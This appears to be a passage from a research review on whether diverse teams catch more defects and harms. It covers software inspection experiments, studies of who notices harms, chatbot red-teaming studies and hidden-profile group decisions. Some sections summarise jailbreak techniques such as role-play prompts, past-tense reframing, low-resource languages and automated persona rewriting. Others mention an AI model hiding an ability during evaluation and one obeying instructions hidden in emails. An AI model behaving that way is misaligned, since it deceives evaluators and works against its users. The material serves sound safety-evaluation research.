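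Mixing the methods helped. On the medium documents, a student with the checklist missed 66% of the defects on average and a student with the tool missed 44%. If their misses had been independent, a pair with one of each would have missed about 29%, but it missed only 22%. In teams of four, four checklist users missed 32% of the defects in the medium documents and four tool users missed 15%, while two of each missed only 4%. On the long documents, the same three kinds of team missed 37%, 14% and 7%. The mixed teams missed fewer defects than the all-tool teams even though the checklist users were, on average, clearly worse inspectors. Students using the tool were better at noticing missing or superfluous requirements, and students using the checklist were better at noticing wrong ones.

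The result for methods deserves more trust than the result for majors. Every student tried both methods, so the ability of particular students is unlikely to explain the difference, whereas comparing majors means comparing different students. The result for methods also fits the railway signalling experiment, where students who checked code and students who tested it tended to miss different defects. However, Li and colleagues built 7,260 mixed teams of four for the short documents from only 23 people, so their significance tests count the same students many times. They also picked two methods with as little in common as possible, and two similar checklists would presumably make less difference.

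It may also matter that the participants were students. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) lists earlier studies that tested both students and professionals. In one, 48 graduate students and 18 professionals compared ways of inspecting requirements. They agreed on which way was better, although their absolute performance differed. In another, with 42 students and 32 professionals, reading code worked better for the professionals. Student experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to which method is better, but a poor one to how many defects a working team would find.

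### Mixing learning styles

Goswami, Walia and Singh (2015), in *Using Learning Styles of Software Professionals to Improve their Inspection Team Performance*, tried to mix ways of thinking, a form of cognitive diversity. They gave 19 developers at an IT company a 44-question survey about how they prefer to take in information, which places people on four scales, such as visual or verbal and active or reflective. Each developer then spent an hour using a checklist to look for faults in a ten-page specification for a system that bundles loans for sale. The specification contained 30 planted faults.

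The researchers sorted the developers into clusters with similar answers and merged their fault lists into every possible team of two to ten people. Teams with members from more clusters found more faults. Teams of five found 13.42 faults on average when all members came from one cluster and 17.45 when each came from a different cluster.

Four extra faults out of 30 would be a large gain, but the statistics behind it are weak. The number of clusters explained about 7% of the variation in what teams of five found, and between 0.4% and 8.5% across all team sizes. For teams of three, the published correlation would imply 15%, which does not match its published square. Goswami and colleagues call the relationship strong because most of the results were highly significant. But the significance test treats the 11,628 possible teams of five as separate pieces of evidence, although they all come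 from the same 19 developers, each of whom belongs to 3,060 teams.

The single-cluster teams are also an unreliable baseline. Only a cluster with at least five members can supply a team of five, so the 13.42 depends on the few clusters that were large enough. If the people in them were poor inspectors, any team that included outsiders would look better. Experience also confounds the result, because the style group that found the most faults included people with a lot of experience in analysing requirements.

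The questionnaire also may not measure anything that matters for inspection. Goswami and colleagues assume that people process information better when it comes in their preferred style. In 2008 the psychologist Harold Pashler and three colleagues reviewed the research on this idea in education and found almost no properly designed studies that supported it. Goswami and colleagues call the questionnaire's underlying model the most advanced available, citing a newsletter article titled "Are learning styles invalid? (Hint: No!)" by Richard Felder, who helped to create the model.

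Measuring what people can do, instead of what they say they prefer, may be a better way to study cognitive diversity. Earlier researchers separately studied abilities such as working memory and mentally rotating objects. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) considers abilities together and reports that they jointly determine how much diagrams help an inspector, so studying one ability at a time can mislead. A manager who wanted to mix inspectors by ability would need to know which combinations matter, and inspection research has not yet identified them.

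### Assigning a viewpoint to each reader

If people with different backgrounds read differently, a company might get the same benefit by telling its existing staff to read differently. In the 1990s, Basili, Green and colleagues studied a technique for doing this called perspective-based reading. Each reviewer reads the document from a particular viewpoint, such as a tester's, developer's or user's, and follows instructions written for it. A reviewer reading as a tester might draft test cases and notice when a requirement is too vague to test. Basili and colleagues assumed that the viewpoints would together cover more of the document.

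Experiments that assign perspectives to readers have had mixed results. Li and colleagues cite one in which readers with assigned perspectives found 51.5% of the defects, compared with 36.5% for readers with a checklist and 32.5% for readers with no set method. In another experiment they cite, readers with assigned perspectives found only 37%. *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* (2004) describes a trial in which 54 undergraduates inspected design documents. Teams using perspectives did not differ significantly from teams using checklists.

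These comparisons don't show whether the viewpoints lead people to different defects. Readers might do better just because a definite task keeps them attentive, in which case the whole team could follow the same instructions and benefit as much. *Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) tested this with 30 graduate students, ten in each of the roles of user, designer and tester. The three groups found defects at similar rates, and there was no significant difference in which defects they found. The sample is small, but the result doesn't support the idea that playing different roles widens coverage.

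Assigned viewpoints are probably limited because a role changes what reviewers look for without changing what they know. Suppose a software engineer reads the specification for a hospital infusion pump as a nurse would. The engineer can check whether the buttons make sense. But if nurses on a busy ward silence a certain alarm because it goes off too often, the engineer won't learn that by reading as a nurse.

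Giving reviewers different procedures seems to vary the defects they find more than giving them different roles. Li and colleagues' two methods, like those in the railway experiment, had participants physically do different things, and the participants found different defects. But when only someone with particular knowledge can see a defect, a company needs that person, or at least a conversation with them.

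### Reading separately and meeting afterwards

Most of these experiments use nominal teams, whose members work separately and whose lists the researchers merge. This would underestimate real teams if people found many more defects by talking to each other. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports the software engineer Watts Humphrey's figure that about 25% of defects first come up at the meeting. A study of 50 design inspections in industry found about 5%. An earlier experiment with graduate students, led by Adam Porter, found a similarly low share, and the gain was offset by meeting losses, which are defects that someone noticed while reading but the team never reported.

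The 2004 trial with 54 undergraduates compared nominal teams with teams that held meetings. The meetings found no significant number of new defects, and the teams that held them were less effective overall but reported fewer false positives. Meetings are therefore better for sorting findings than for producing them. A team that wants coverage could merge its members' lists first and then meet to decide which items are real, provided that somebody keeps the items the meeting rejects.

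Team size may matter less than managers expect. Porter and colleagues ran their 1997 experiment on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, they randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each piece of code, and sometimes had a second team inspect it too. Neither the number of reviewers nor the use of a second team significantly affected how many defects the inspections found, though some combinations made the process much slower.

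The 11 regular reviewers had similar backgrounds and had all been with the organisation for at least five years, so extra reviewers of the same kind may have added little. But Porter and colleagues also noticed that reviewers often found completely different sets of defects, which should have made larger teams more effective. The data were too noisy to settle the matter. Nobody knew how many defects each piece of code contained, so the researchers compared the number found per thousand lines, which depends on how buggy the code is as well as how well it was reviewed.

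Nominal results may be too optimistic for mixed teams, because merging reviewers' lists counts every real defect, including any that colleagues would have dismissed in a meeting. For example, four programmers might dismiss a fault noticed by an electrical engineer because they don't understand it. None of these inspection experiments measured whether meeting losses are larger when the person raising the warning has a different background from everyone else.

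### Open-source projects

Researchers can study far more teams by analysing projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and keep a record of every change. But they cannot control who joins which project, and they seldom know how many defects the code contains.

Cynthia and Roy (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Gender Diversity on Code Quality*, examined 195 projects that accompany published AI research, each with two to six contributors. The researchers used software to infer the contributors' genders from their names and locations, and corrected some errors by hand. They counted 39 projects as diverse, meaning that at least one woman worked with men. An automatic checker scored the code. The diverse projects tended to have less complex code and fewer "code smells", which are patterns that make code hard to maintain. They also had more security hotspots, which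 are pieces of code that someone should check for a possible weakness.

Cynthia and Roy treat the fewer smells as a sign of better code, and suggest that the extra hotspots may come from variations in coding practice rather than real security risks. Both readings could be right, but their data don't justify counting the favourable measure and discounting the unfavourable one. They call the code quality results exploratory and ran no significance test on them because the groups were too small. Only five of the diverse projects, for example, were of medium size.

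The definition of a diverse project may also confound gender with team size. About a tenth of the contributors Cynthia and Roy identified were women. If women joined projects at random, 19% of two-person projects would include at least one woman, and 47% of six-person projects would. The diverse group would therefore tend to contain larger teams, which might write different code for reasons unrelated to gender. Cynthia and Roy acknowledge that team experience and project scope could also explain the differences. The study also didn't ask anyone to look for a known set of defects, and a low count of code smells in a team's code is little evidence of which failures its members would notice.

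Cynthia and Roy also review earlier research on GitHub by Vasilescu and colleagues, who found that teams with a greater mix of genders and lengths of service were more productive. This doesn't show that such teams catch more failures, and the productivity could have led to the mix, since a thriving project attracts more people and therefore more kinds of people.

Other studies in the review suggest that a project's membership doesn't reliably show who reviews its code or whose work it accepts. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that women carried out 25% fewer code reviews than men, so a project could have many women and still rely mostly on men to find its defects. Terrell and colleagues found that projects accepted women's proposed changes more often than men's when the contributor's gender was hidden, and less often when it was visible. If reviewers are also less likely to act on warnings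 from people they know to be women, a fault could go unfixed even after someone notices it.

The effect of nationality would be even harder to isolate. In the Turkish experiment, proficiency in English affected how well people inspected requirements, so anyone comparing single-country projects with international ones would have to separate the effect of a different outlook from that of reading in a second language.

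Studies of large projects also suggest that more contributors don't necessarily make software safer. In 2009 the software engineers Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams studied security flaws in a version of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files that fewer had changed. The extra developers may not have caused the flaws, because complicated, heavily used files need changes from more people, offer more places for mistakes and attract more people hunting for vulnerabilities. The number of developers also doesn't measure how much they differed from one another, since nine people with the same training count the same as nine people from nine professions.

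## Whether gender, ethnicity and lived experience change the harms people notice

Most defects in a software specification don't harm one group more than another, so there is little reason to expect men and women to notice different ones. The argument that demographically diverse teams notice a wider range of problems is more plausible when a failure mainly harms one group. Someone who has been pregnant probably knows how badly a seat belt can fit, and may raise the problem at a car maker's design review when nobody else does.

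### What researchers choose to study

In 2021 Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson published a study in *Science* of more than 430,000 US biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010. They used software to identify each patent's purpose from its text. All-female teams of inventors were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health, according to *Patently underrepresented* (2021), a summary from IESE Business School, where Samila teaches. Teams with a female majority were 18% more likely to do so.

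Part of the gap arises because more women work in fields such as gynaecology. But IESE Business School reports that the pattern also held within narrow areas of invention, which suggests that women in other fields, such as eye surgery, also see opportunities to help women. McGill University's *Patently harmful* describes a finding closer to catching a failure, that female inventors were more likely to test whether an invention affects men and women differently, for example whether a drug has worse side effects in women.

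Patents show what inventors worked on, which may differ from what they noticed. A man may know about a problem but doubt that a solution would sell, or fail to persuade his employer to pay for the work. *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020) found that when women's share of the inventors in a research area rose by 10 percentage points, the share of patents focused on women's needs rose by 1.2 points. Authority also seems to matter, because the increase appeared only when women led the teams, not when they had supporting roles. A company that adds a woman to a team without giving her any say over its direction may therefore see no change in the team's output.

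Medical papers show a similar pattern. In 2017 Mathias Wullum Nielsen and colleagues examined more than 1.5 million of them and found that the more women authors a paper had, the more likely it was to analyse sex or gender, after adjusting for country, disease and research area. Times Higher Education's *Diversity concerns as biomedical papers ‘ignore sex as variable’* describes a larger study, of 11.5 million papers, in which those with women as first and last authors were significantly more likely to report the sex of the subjects. Neither study establishes what causes the pattern. Nielsen's team thought that women might pay more attention to sex and gender, or might be drawn to fields where researchers already do (Medical Xpress, 2017).

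Truffa and Wong (2025), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, come closer to establishing a cause. They studied 76 all-male US universities that began to admit women at different times between 1960 and 1990, and compared the change in each university's research afterwards with the trend elsewhere. Admitting women led to a 44% increase in publications on gender-related subjects. Much of the increase came from men already on the faculty, who shifted their research towards these subjects, and Truffa and Wong attribute this largely to contact with more diverse students and colleagues.

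If the same thing happens in small teams, counting the problems that only the newcomer finds would understate her contribution, because her colleagues would start to notice such problems too. It would also mean that a team can gain some of the missing knowledge through regular contact with outsiders.

### The same assignment for 400 engineers

Inventors and academics have some freedom to choose their topics, whereas members of a safety team often share a task. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's maths ability from the biographical details on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers ran each program on 20,000 people whose scores on an international test they already had, which gave them 8.2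 million predictions to check.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people, a common problem with real data, and another received representative data. The other two groups received the unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them also received a short, jargon-free guide to correcting the problem. To measure bias, the researchers compared the programs' predictions for pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

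Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. They found none for engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers, either. Most of the bias came from the flawed training data. But the engineers' prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially gender. Two men's programs tended to be wrong about the same applicants, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave more accurate results than averaging two men's.

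These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Suppose, hypothetically, that every engineer's program underrates women by 5 points and also misjudges individual applicants by about 10 points in either direction. Averaging two programs doesn't remove the 5-point bias, because both have it. The individual errors partly cancel out, and they cancel more when the programs make different ones. If the two programs' individual errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging reduces the typical error from 10 points to 8.9. If the errors are uncorrelated, it falls to 7.1. A mixed pair can therefore be more accurate than a pair of men and just as biased. Similarly, two reviewers with different blind spots miss fewer faults together than two with the same ones.

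The finding on bias counts against the idea that people automatically notice unfairness to their own group. This may not be surprising in this case, since the bias came from a gap in a dataset, and being a woman does not help an engineer see who is missing from the data. Technical knowledge did help. Engineers who understood the guide reduced the bias in their programs, although most did not follow it. The simple reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors less variable rather than by reducing bias.

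The experiment is a limited test of team composition. The researchers could randomly assign data and reminders but not gender or ethnicity. Only 29% of the engineers were women and about 5% were Black or Latino, so a modest difference between groups could have gone undetected. Cowgill and colleagues also averaged the predictions of people who had worked alone instead of studying actual mixed teams.

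### Twenty-seven pairs of students

A later experiment appears to show that diverse teams do make fairer decisions. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) had 54 software engineering students work in randomly formed pairs on a fictional bank's AI system for approving loans. Each pair agreed on a priority for each of 24 proposed features, from 4 (build immediately) to 1 (do not build). Three reviewers had already classed eight of the features as good for fairness, eight as risky and eight as neutral. One risky feature would have flagged applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

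After the task, the students filled in an anonymous form about their gender, race, sexual orientation, disability, neurodivergence and socioeconomic background. The researchers classed a pair as diverse if at least one member identified as LGBTQIA+. A pair's pro-fairness score is the number of fair features it rated 4 plus the number of risky features it rated 1. Its error score is the number of fair features it rated 1 plus the number of risky features it rated 4.

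| Average per pair | 13 LGBTQ-diverse pairs | 14 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features rated 4 (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky features rated 1 (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Pro-fairness score (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Error score (of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The difference in pro-fairness scores is less than half a feature out of 16. The diverse pairs would have lost their lead if they had given different ratings to six of the 208 fair and risky features they assessed. The difference in errors is even smaller, and the published figures for it are inconsistent. Every rating of a fair or risky feature was a 1, a 4 or something in between, so the errors can be calculated by subtracting all the other ratings from the total. This gives 2.23 errors per diverse pair and 2.21 per other pair, which reverses the result.

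Magalhães and colleagues ran no statistical tests because they considered their sample too small. They still describe the difference in errors as "not statistically significant", which only a test could establish.

The diverse pairs were also not consistently better. They rejected more of the risky features, but the other pairs gave top priority to more of the fair ones. The diverse pairs may have been more sensitive to harm, or they may have tended to rate all features lower. Their ratings of the eight neutral features could help settle this, but the researchers left them out of the comparison.

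The researchers' interpretation also favours the diverse pairs. They read those pairs' middling ratings of fair features as careful consideration, but read the other pairs' middling ratings of risky features as hesitation about rejecting harm.

The timing of the classification is also a problem. Collecting the forms afterwards protected the students' privacy, and the researchers explain that they could not ethically have demanded the information in advance. But they chose sexual orientation only after collecting data on six characteristics, because it divided the pairs into two groups of similar size. LGBTQ students may also have differed from their classmates in other ways, such as gender or interest in social issues, and random pairing does not control for those differences.

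The paper's title says that diversity promotes fairness, and the researchers write in the discussion that inclusive teams improve the fairness and reliability of AI systems. But nobody in the experiment built a system, and the data are consistent with no difference between the pairs. The researchers are more careful in the limitations section, where they present the findings as a guide for later studies and disclaim any statistical generalisation. Even a clear difference would have been weak evidence about noticing harms, because the students rated features that other people had written and did not have to think of dangers missing from the list.

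### Matching testers to the group concerned

Red teamers have to think of dangers for themselves. In one of the first large public studies of their work, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get chatbots to behave badly. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, about four in five were White. The researchers collected the data anonymously, so they could not link a tester's background to the kind of attack the tester tried or how well it worked. Even with that link, the results would have depended heavily on a few individuals, because about 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks.

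Two years later, Google DeepMind researchers tested the link directly in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). They told each tester which rule to try to make the chatbot break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. The groups were combinations of four racial labels and three gender labels. For half of these attacks, the tester belonged to the target group. Other participants then rated whether the chatbot had broken the rule in each conversation, and most of these raters also belonged to the target group.

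In a study by Weidinger and colleagues, testers who belonged to the target group got the chatbot to break some rule in 41% of their attacks, compared with 35% for outsiders. Outsiders did slightly better on the specific rule they had been told to make it break, at 29% against 26%. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is evidence against the idea that members of a group are better at provoking abuse of it. The researchers had also expected members to write more realistic attacks, because they know the insults that people actually use, but success rates don't measure realism or show whether members found failures that outsiders would have missed.

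Raters who belonged to the target group judged more harshly. They said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) The gap was wider for hate speech, where members saw a violation in 50% of conversations and outsiders in about 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

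Weidinger and colleagues cite five earlier studies in which race, gender or region influenced people's judgments of offensive or adversarial content. Disagreement is common even when raters are not grouped by background. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of earlier attacks, agreement between the reviewers and the original attackers was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect.

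### Finding a failure or judging it more harshly

If two groups of raters flag conversations at different rates, one group may simply be stricter. Suppose members of a group flag 45 of 100 conversations and outsiders flag 39. If the members flagged all 39 of the outsiders' conversations, they have a lower threshold for the same thing, and the outsiders could come close to matching their list by lowering their own threshold. If the two lists share only 25 conversations, they contain 59 in total, and neither group could replace the other by becoming stricter. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing which conversations each group flagged.

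STAR offers some evidence that the groups notice different things. When Weidinger and colleagues read a sample of the disagreements, they found that members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes, such as a compliment that assumes everyone in a group is alike. Outsiders more often objected when a user said something offensive and the chatbot failed to challenge it, but they were more willing to excuse a chatbot that had added a disclaimer. Each group seemed to flag some conversations that the other would let pass, as the coverage argument predicts. But the researchers did not count these cases, so it is unknown how much a mixed group of raters would add.

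Judgments of harm also can't be checked against a known answer. Experimenters can check an inspector's report against the software faults they planted, but they can compare a rater's claim that a story demeans Hispanic women only with other raters' judgments. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a group's own members have relevant expertise and can judge offence against the group more legitimately. The point about expertise belongs to the coverage argument, while the point about legitimacy is closer to the fairness argument.

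A majority vote would discard the objection of a lone member of the group, just as it discards any warning that only one reviewer raises. In STAR, when two raters disagreed strongly, a third person read their written reasons and then gave a rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings. The researchers found that the third person usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side. A team could use the same procedure for any disputed warning, including one about a technical fault.

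### What testers know from experience

More recent research has looked at how people use their experience when they attack a model. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) had 20 testers, all students or graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory term, and often assume their graduates are less able. In a 45-minute session, each tester tried to get a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini to express this prejudice.

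The testers made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. Some attempts drew on details that an outsider would be unlikely to know. One tester, a private tutor, had heard from older students that parents in certain neighbourhoods only wanted tutors from prestigious universities, and had the chatbot play such a parent gossiping about a tutor after an interview. Testers also objected to a subtle kind of response, in which the chatbot described discrimination against *jibangdae* graduates as a fact of life that the graduates had to overcome by themselves. Another tester said that without having experienced the stereotype, "you can't ask deeper questions".

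That belief may be right, but the experiment did not test it, because no outsiders took part. The testers also judged their own success, and the researchers had given them templates for common attack methods. The most popular method, used in 37 of the 82 attempts, was to tell the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, which an outsider could also do.

Outsiders might find it harder to know that there was anything to test. STAR's testers had to target groups from a list of American racial and gender labels, which doesn't include prejudice about where someone went to university. Matching made little difference to the testers' success, perhaps because the researchers had already told everyone which group to attack. Lived experience may help most earlier, when a team decides what belongs on the list. Neither experiment measured this, but researchers could test it by asking people from different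 backgrounds to list groups and stereotypes before they see anyone else's list.

Using people's experience in this way can harm them. Distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the Korean sessions, and the testers came to think that others regarded their group less highly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of their reactions. One described a pounding heartbeat and a tendency to accept what the chatbot said about people like her. The testers' individual self-esteem did not change, though, and most were willing to take part again. Without a comparison group, Kim and colleagues could not tell how much of the distress came from reading abuse of one's own group and how much from reading any abuse. But a company that gives all the racist material to its Black testers, because they are good at judging it, may concentrate the harm on them.

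### Simulated identities

A company could avoid that harm by having an AI model pretend to be the tester. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added this to an existing program that rewrites harmful requests until a target model answers them. They told the rewriting model to adopt a persona, either an expert at manipulation or an ordinary user with a detailed demographic profile. They also tried having a model invent new personas to suit each request. Each version wrote about 2,000 prompts.

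| Persona | Prompts that succeeded | Variety of wording (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| Newly invented experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| Newly invented ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 |

The expert personas raised the success rate far more than the ordinary ones did. The best of them, the historical revisionist, probably worked because it moved requests into the past, such as by asking how people did something in the 1920s. The original program already included this technique as an attack style, so the gain may come more from the technique than from a new perspective. The invented ordinary users produced the most varied wording, which is more relevant to the coverage argument. But two prompts can use different words to expose the same weakness,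 and Deng and colleagues did not count distinct weaknesses.

All the personas also relied on one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rewrote the prompts, answered them and judged whether the answers were harmful. A harm that GPT-4o could not recognise would therefore never have counted as a success. Asking a model to play a mother, or a software engineer to read a specification as a nurse would, can change the questions they ask without giving them a mother's or nurse's knowledge. Deng and colleagues accept that their personas can be stereotypical and fall well short of real experience. They did not design the method to reproduce what people with those identities would do, and suggest that real testers could supply examples from their own experience.

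### Failures that fall on no particular group

A model that deceives its testers, for instance by hiding an ability during an evaluation, does not harm one gender or ethnic group more than another, and no group has long experience of such deception. The main reason to expect demographic diversity to help, that people know about the harms they have experienced, therefore doesn't apply. None of these studies tested whether gender or ethnicity affects who anticipates this kind of failure.

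Cowgill and colleagues provide the closest evidence, because their engineers made errors about applicants of every kind, and those errors still varied with the engineers' gender. Men and women may have tended to approach the same technical problem differently, perhaps because of different training or habits. If that were also true of safety researchers, a mixed team might overlook fewer failures of any kind. But the experiment measured the accuracy of numerical predictions, and a team that has never considered deception has no predictions about it to average.

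Testers' instructions seem to strongly influence what they look for. Weidinger and colleagues compared conversations from their own project, STAR, with those from Anthropic's 2022 study and a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference. STAR's testers, whom the researchers had told to look for prejudice, produced 1,013 conversations in the gender and racial bias category, compared with 140 from Anthropic's testers and 45 from the contest. The researchers also included conversations that real users had flagged because a chatbot had done something undesirable. Of these, 954 were about advice and recommendations and 426 about software and image analysis. The three groups of testers together produced only 88 and 12 conversations in those categories, despite contributing more than three times as many conversations overall. Some of the gap arose because STAR's testers could not upload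 files, but the rest suggests that large and fairly varied groups of testers can all overlook ordinary failures when nobody tells them to look for them.

A lack of technical knowledge may explain other omissions. Anthropic's 2022 models were trained on computer code, but none of the crowdworkers asked them to write a harmful program. Ganguli and colleagues thought that recruiting more domain experts might have led to such requests. Anthropic's staff also attacked the models successfully by asking them to play a malevolent character, an approach missing from the crowdworkers' data. The staff had worked with the models for longer and knew how readily the models tried to help, which may have given them the idea.

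It is not always obvious in advance whether a failure will affect one group or everyone. Heart attacks and strokes affect both sexes, yet McGill University reports that female inventors were more likely to see how existing treatments for these conditions could work better for women. In AI, Weidinger and colleagues note that most red teaming takes place in English, and cite *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, a paper about getting past a model's safeguards by using languages that are scarce in its training data. A model that gives out dangerous instructions threatens everyone, but a tester who speaks one of these languages is more likely to think of trying it.

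That advantage comes from language skills, which tend to go with nationality, and a manager can ask applicants about them. A tester without them could also use translation software once somebody had suggested the idea. For deception, people who have investigated fraud or interviewed unreliable witnesses may have the comparable experience. Researchers could test this by training a model to hide an ability, giving it to teams that differ in gender and ethnicity and to teams that differ in profession, and recording which teams think to look for the hidden ability.

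## Whether teams use what their members know

A tester who speaks a language none of her colleagues know may think of an attack nobody else would try. Her team benefits only if she mentions the idea, the others understand it and they take it into account in the final decision. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied whether teams use what their members know with hidden profiles, decision tasks in which members can find the right answer only if they share facts that each holds alone.

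### How a team can decide against its own evidence

Suppose three people must decide whether to release an AI model that reads and sends customers' email. Between them they know nine equally important facts.

| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The model passed the standard safety tests | Release | All three |
| The previous version drew few complaints | Release | All three |
| Customers can report a bad email with one click | Release | All three |
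| The model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in an email | Delay | Red teamer |
| Last month's patch for that fault did not work | Delay | Red teamer |
| The test accounts never received password resets | Delay | Engineer |
| The logs do not record which emails the model forwards | Delay | Engineer |
| Many customers use the same address for their bank | Delay | Support manager |
| Few customers realise that automatic sending is on | Delay | Support manager |

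Each of the three members knows three reasons to release the model and two reasons to delay it, so they all arrive at the meeting in favour of release. Between them, though, they know six reasons to delay. Some of these facts are more worrying together. For instance, the tests left out password resets, which matters more because customers use the same address for their bank, and no member knows both facts.

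The psychologists Stasser and Titus (1985) argued in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* that discussion often fails to bring out facts that only some members know. In their model, people mention only some of what they know. A fact that several members know is more likely to come up, because any of them might mention it. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

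If each member of the invented team has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. Each member would hear, on average, 1.2 of the four reasons to delay that the others hold, for a total of 3.2 reasons to delay against 3 to release, which is barely enough to change anyone's mind. If members mention facts that count against their own preference only 20% of the time, the total is 2.8 and the team releases the model. Adding people makes the imbalance worse. In a group of six, a fact that everyone knows comes up 88% of the time, while a fact that only one person knows still comes up 30% of the time.

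### The experiments on hidden profiles

Stasser and Titus tested their model on 228 students at Miami University in Ohio. In groups of four, the students chose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. Candidates B and C each had four good points, eight neutral ones and four bad ones. Other students had rated these points beforehand, so the "best" candidate was the one with the most qualities students wanted.

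In 18 groups, every member read the full description, and 83% of the groups chose A. In the remaining groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of its good ones, with a different two for each person. Together, the members of each group could have pieced together the full description by talking. Only 18% of the 38 such groups that reached a decision chose A.

Discussion did not correct the members' mistaken first impressions. In one version of the task, 25% of the students preferred A before the discussion and 20% afterwards. In the other, the share fell from 21% to 17%. The groups nearly always chose whichever candidate had the most support at the start, and all seven groups that chose A included at least two members who already favoured A. After the discussion, students remembered more of the good points of the candidate they had chosen, and every member had read most of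 those points beforehand.

The researchers had told the students that their colleagues might have different information. But the students had handed back their descriptions before the discussion and had to rely on memory. A safety team that could consult its notes might do better.

In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. They also talked far more about shared facts than about facts that only one person held. Groups that brought out a larger share of the unshared facts made better decisions. It made no difference whether members talked face to face or through computers.

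In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Every member knew half the clues, and the other half were divided among them. Only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A long meeting spent repeating what everyone already knows may therefore feel thorough without improving the decision.

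Most of these experiments used students, but experience may not solve the problem. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (*Quality of group decisions by board members*, 2021) gave board members a hidden profile and concluded that the members seemed unaware of the bias in their decisions. People who don't notice that they have failed to pool their knowledge have little reason to change how they run meetings.

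Hidden profiles are an extreme case, however. The experimenters arrange the facts so that everyone's first impression is wrong, which Stasser and Titus describe as the most challenging arrangement. In many real meetings the first impression is right, and a group loses nothing by accepting it. The experiments also use many mild facts of similar weight, whereas a safety warning may be a single alarming fact. The research therefore shows how a team can fail to use what its members know, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to safety teams.

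### Disagreement before the meeting

If groups usually adopt the opinion they start with, they should choose better when members start with different opinions. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested this with 135 groups of three, who chose among four job candidates. When all members initially favoured the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed found it significantly more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong. They did better still if one member had favoured the right candidate from the start. The researchers traced the benefit to more intense and less one-sided discussion.

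Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit. In one version of their experiment, they split the members' initial preferences between the two wrong candidates, and only 12% of those 17 groups chose the right one. The later experiment is the better guide because it had many more groups, but the conflicting results suggest that disagreement does not reliably bring out hidden facts.

Having reviewers write separate notes keeps their findings from getting lost and would also let a manager see whether they disagree. If they all give the same answer, the manager might ask what each of them knows that the others don't, instead of taking the agreement as confirmation.

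Another common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred option regardless of their own view. In an experiment described in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. They also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The researchers cautioned that the benefit may shrink when the right answer is harder to find.

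The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. In an experiment published in 2001, a genuine dissenter prompted others to come up with more and better solutions than any of three versions of a devil's advocate did. In a companion experiment, the devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Listeners may find it easy to dismiss an objection they know the speaker was told to make. But Nemeth mainly measured the ideas people produced, and a group can produce good ideas and still make a bad decision.

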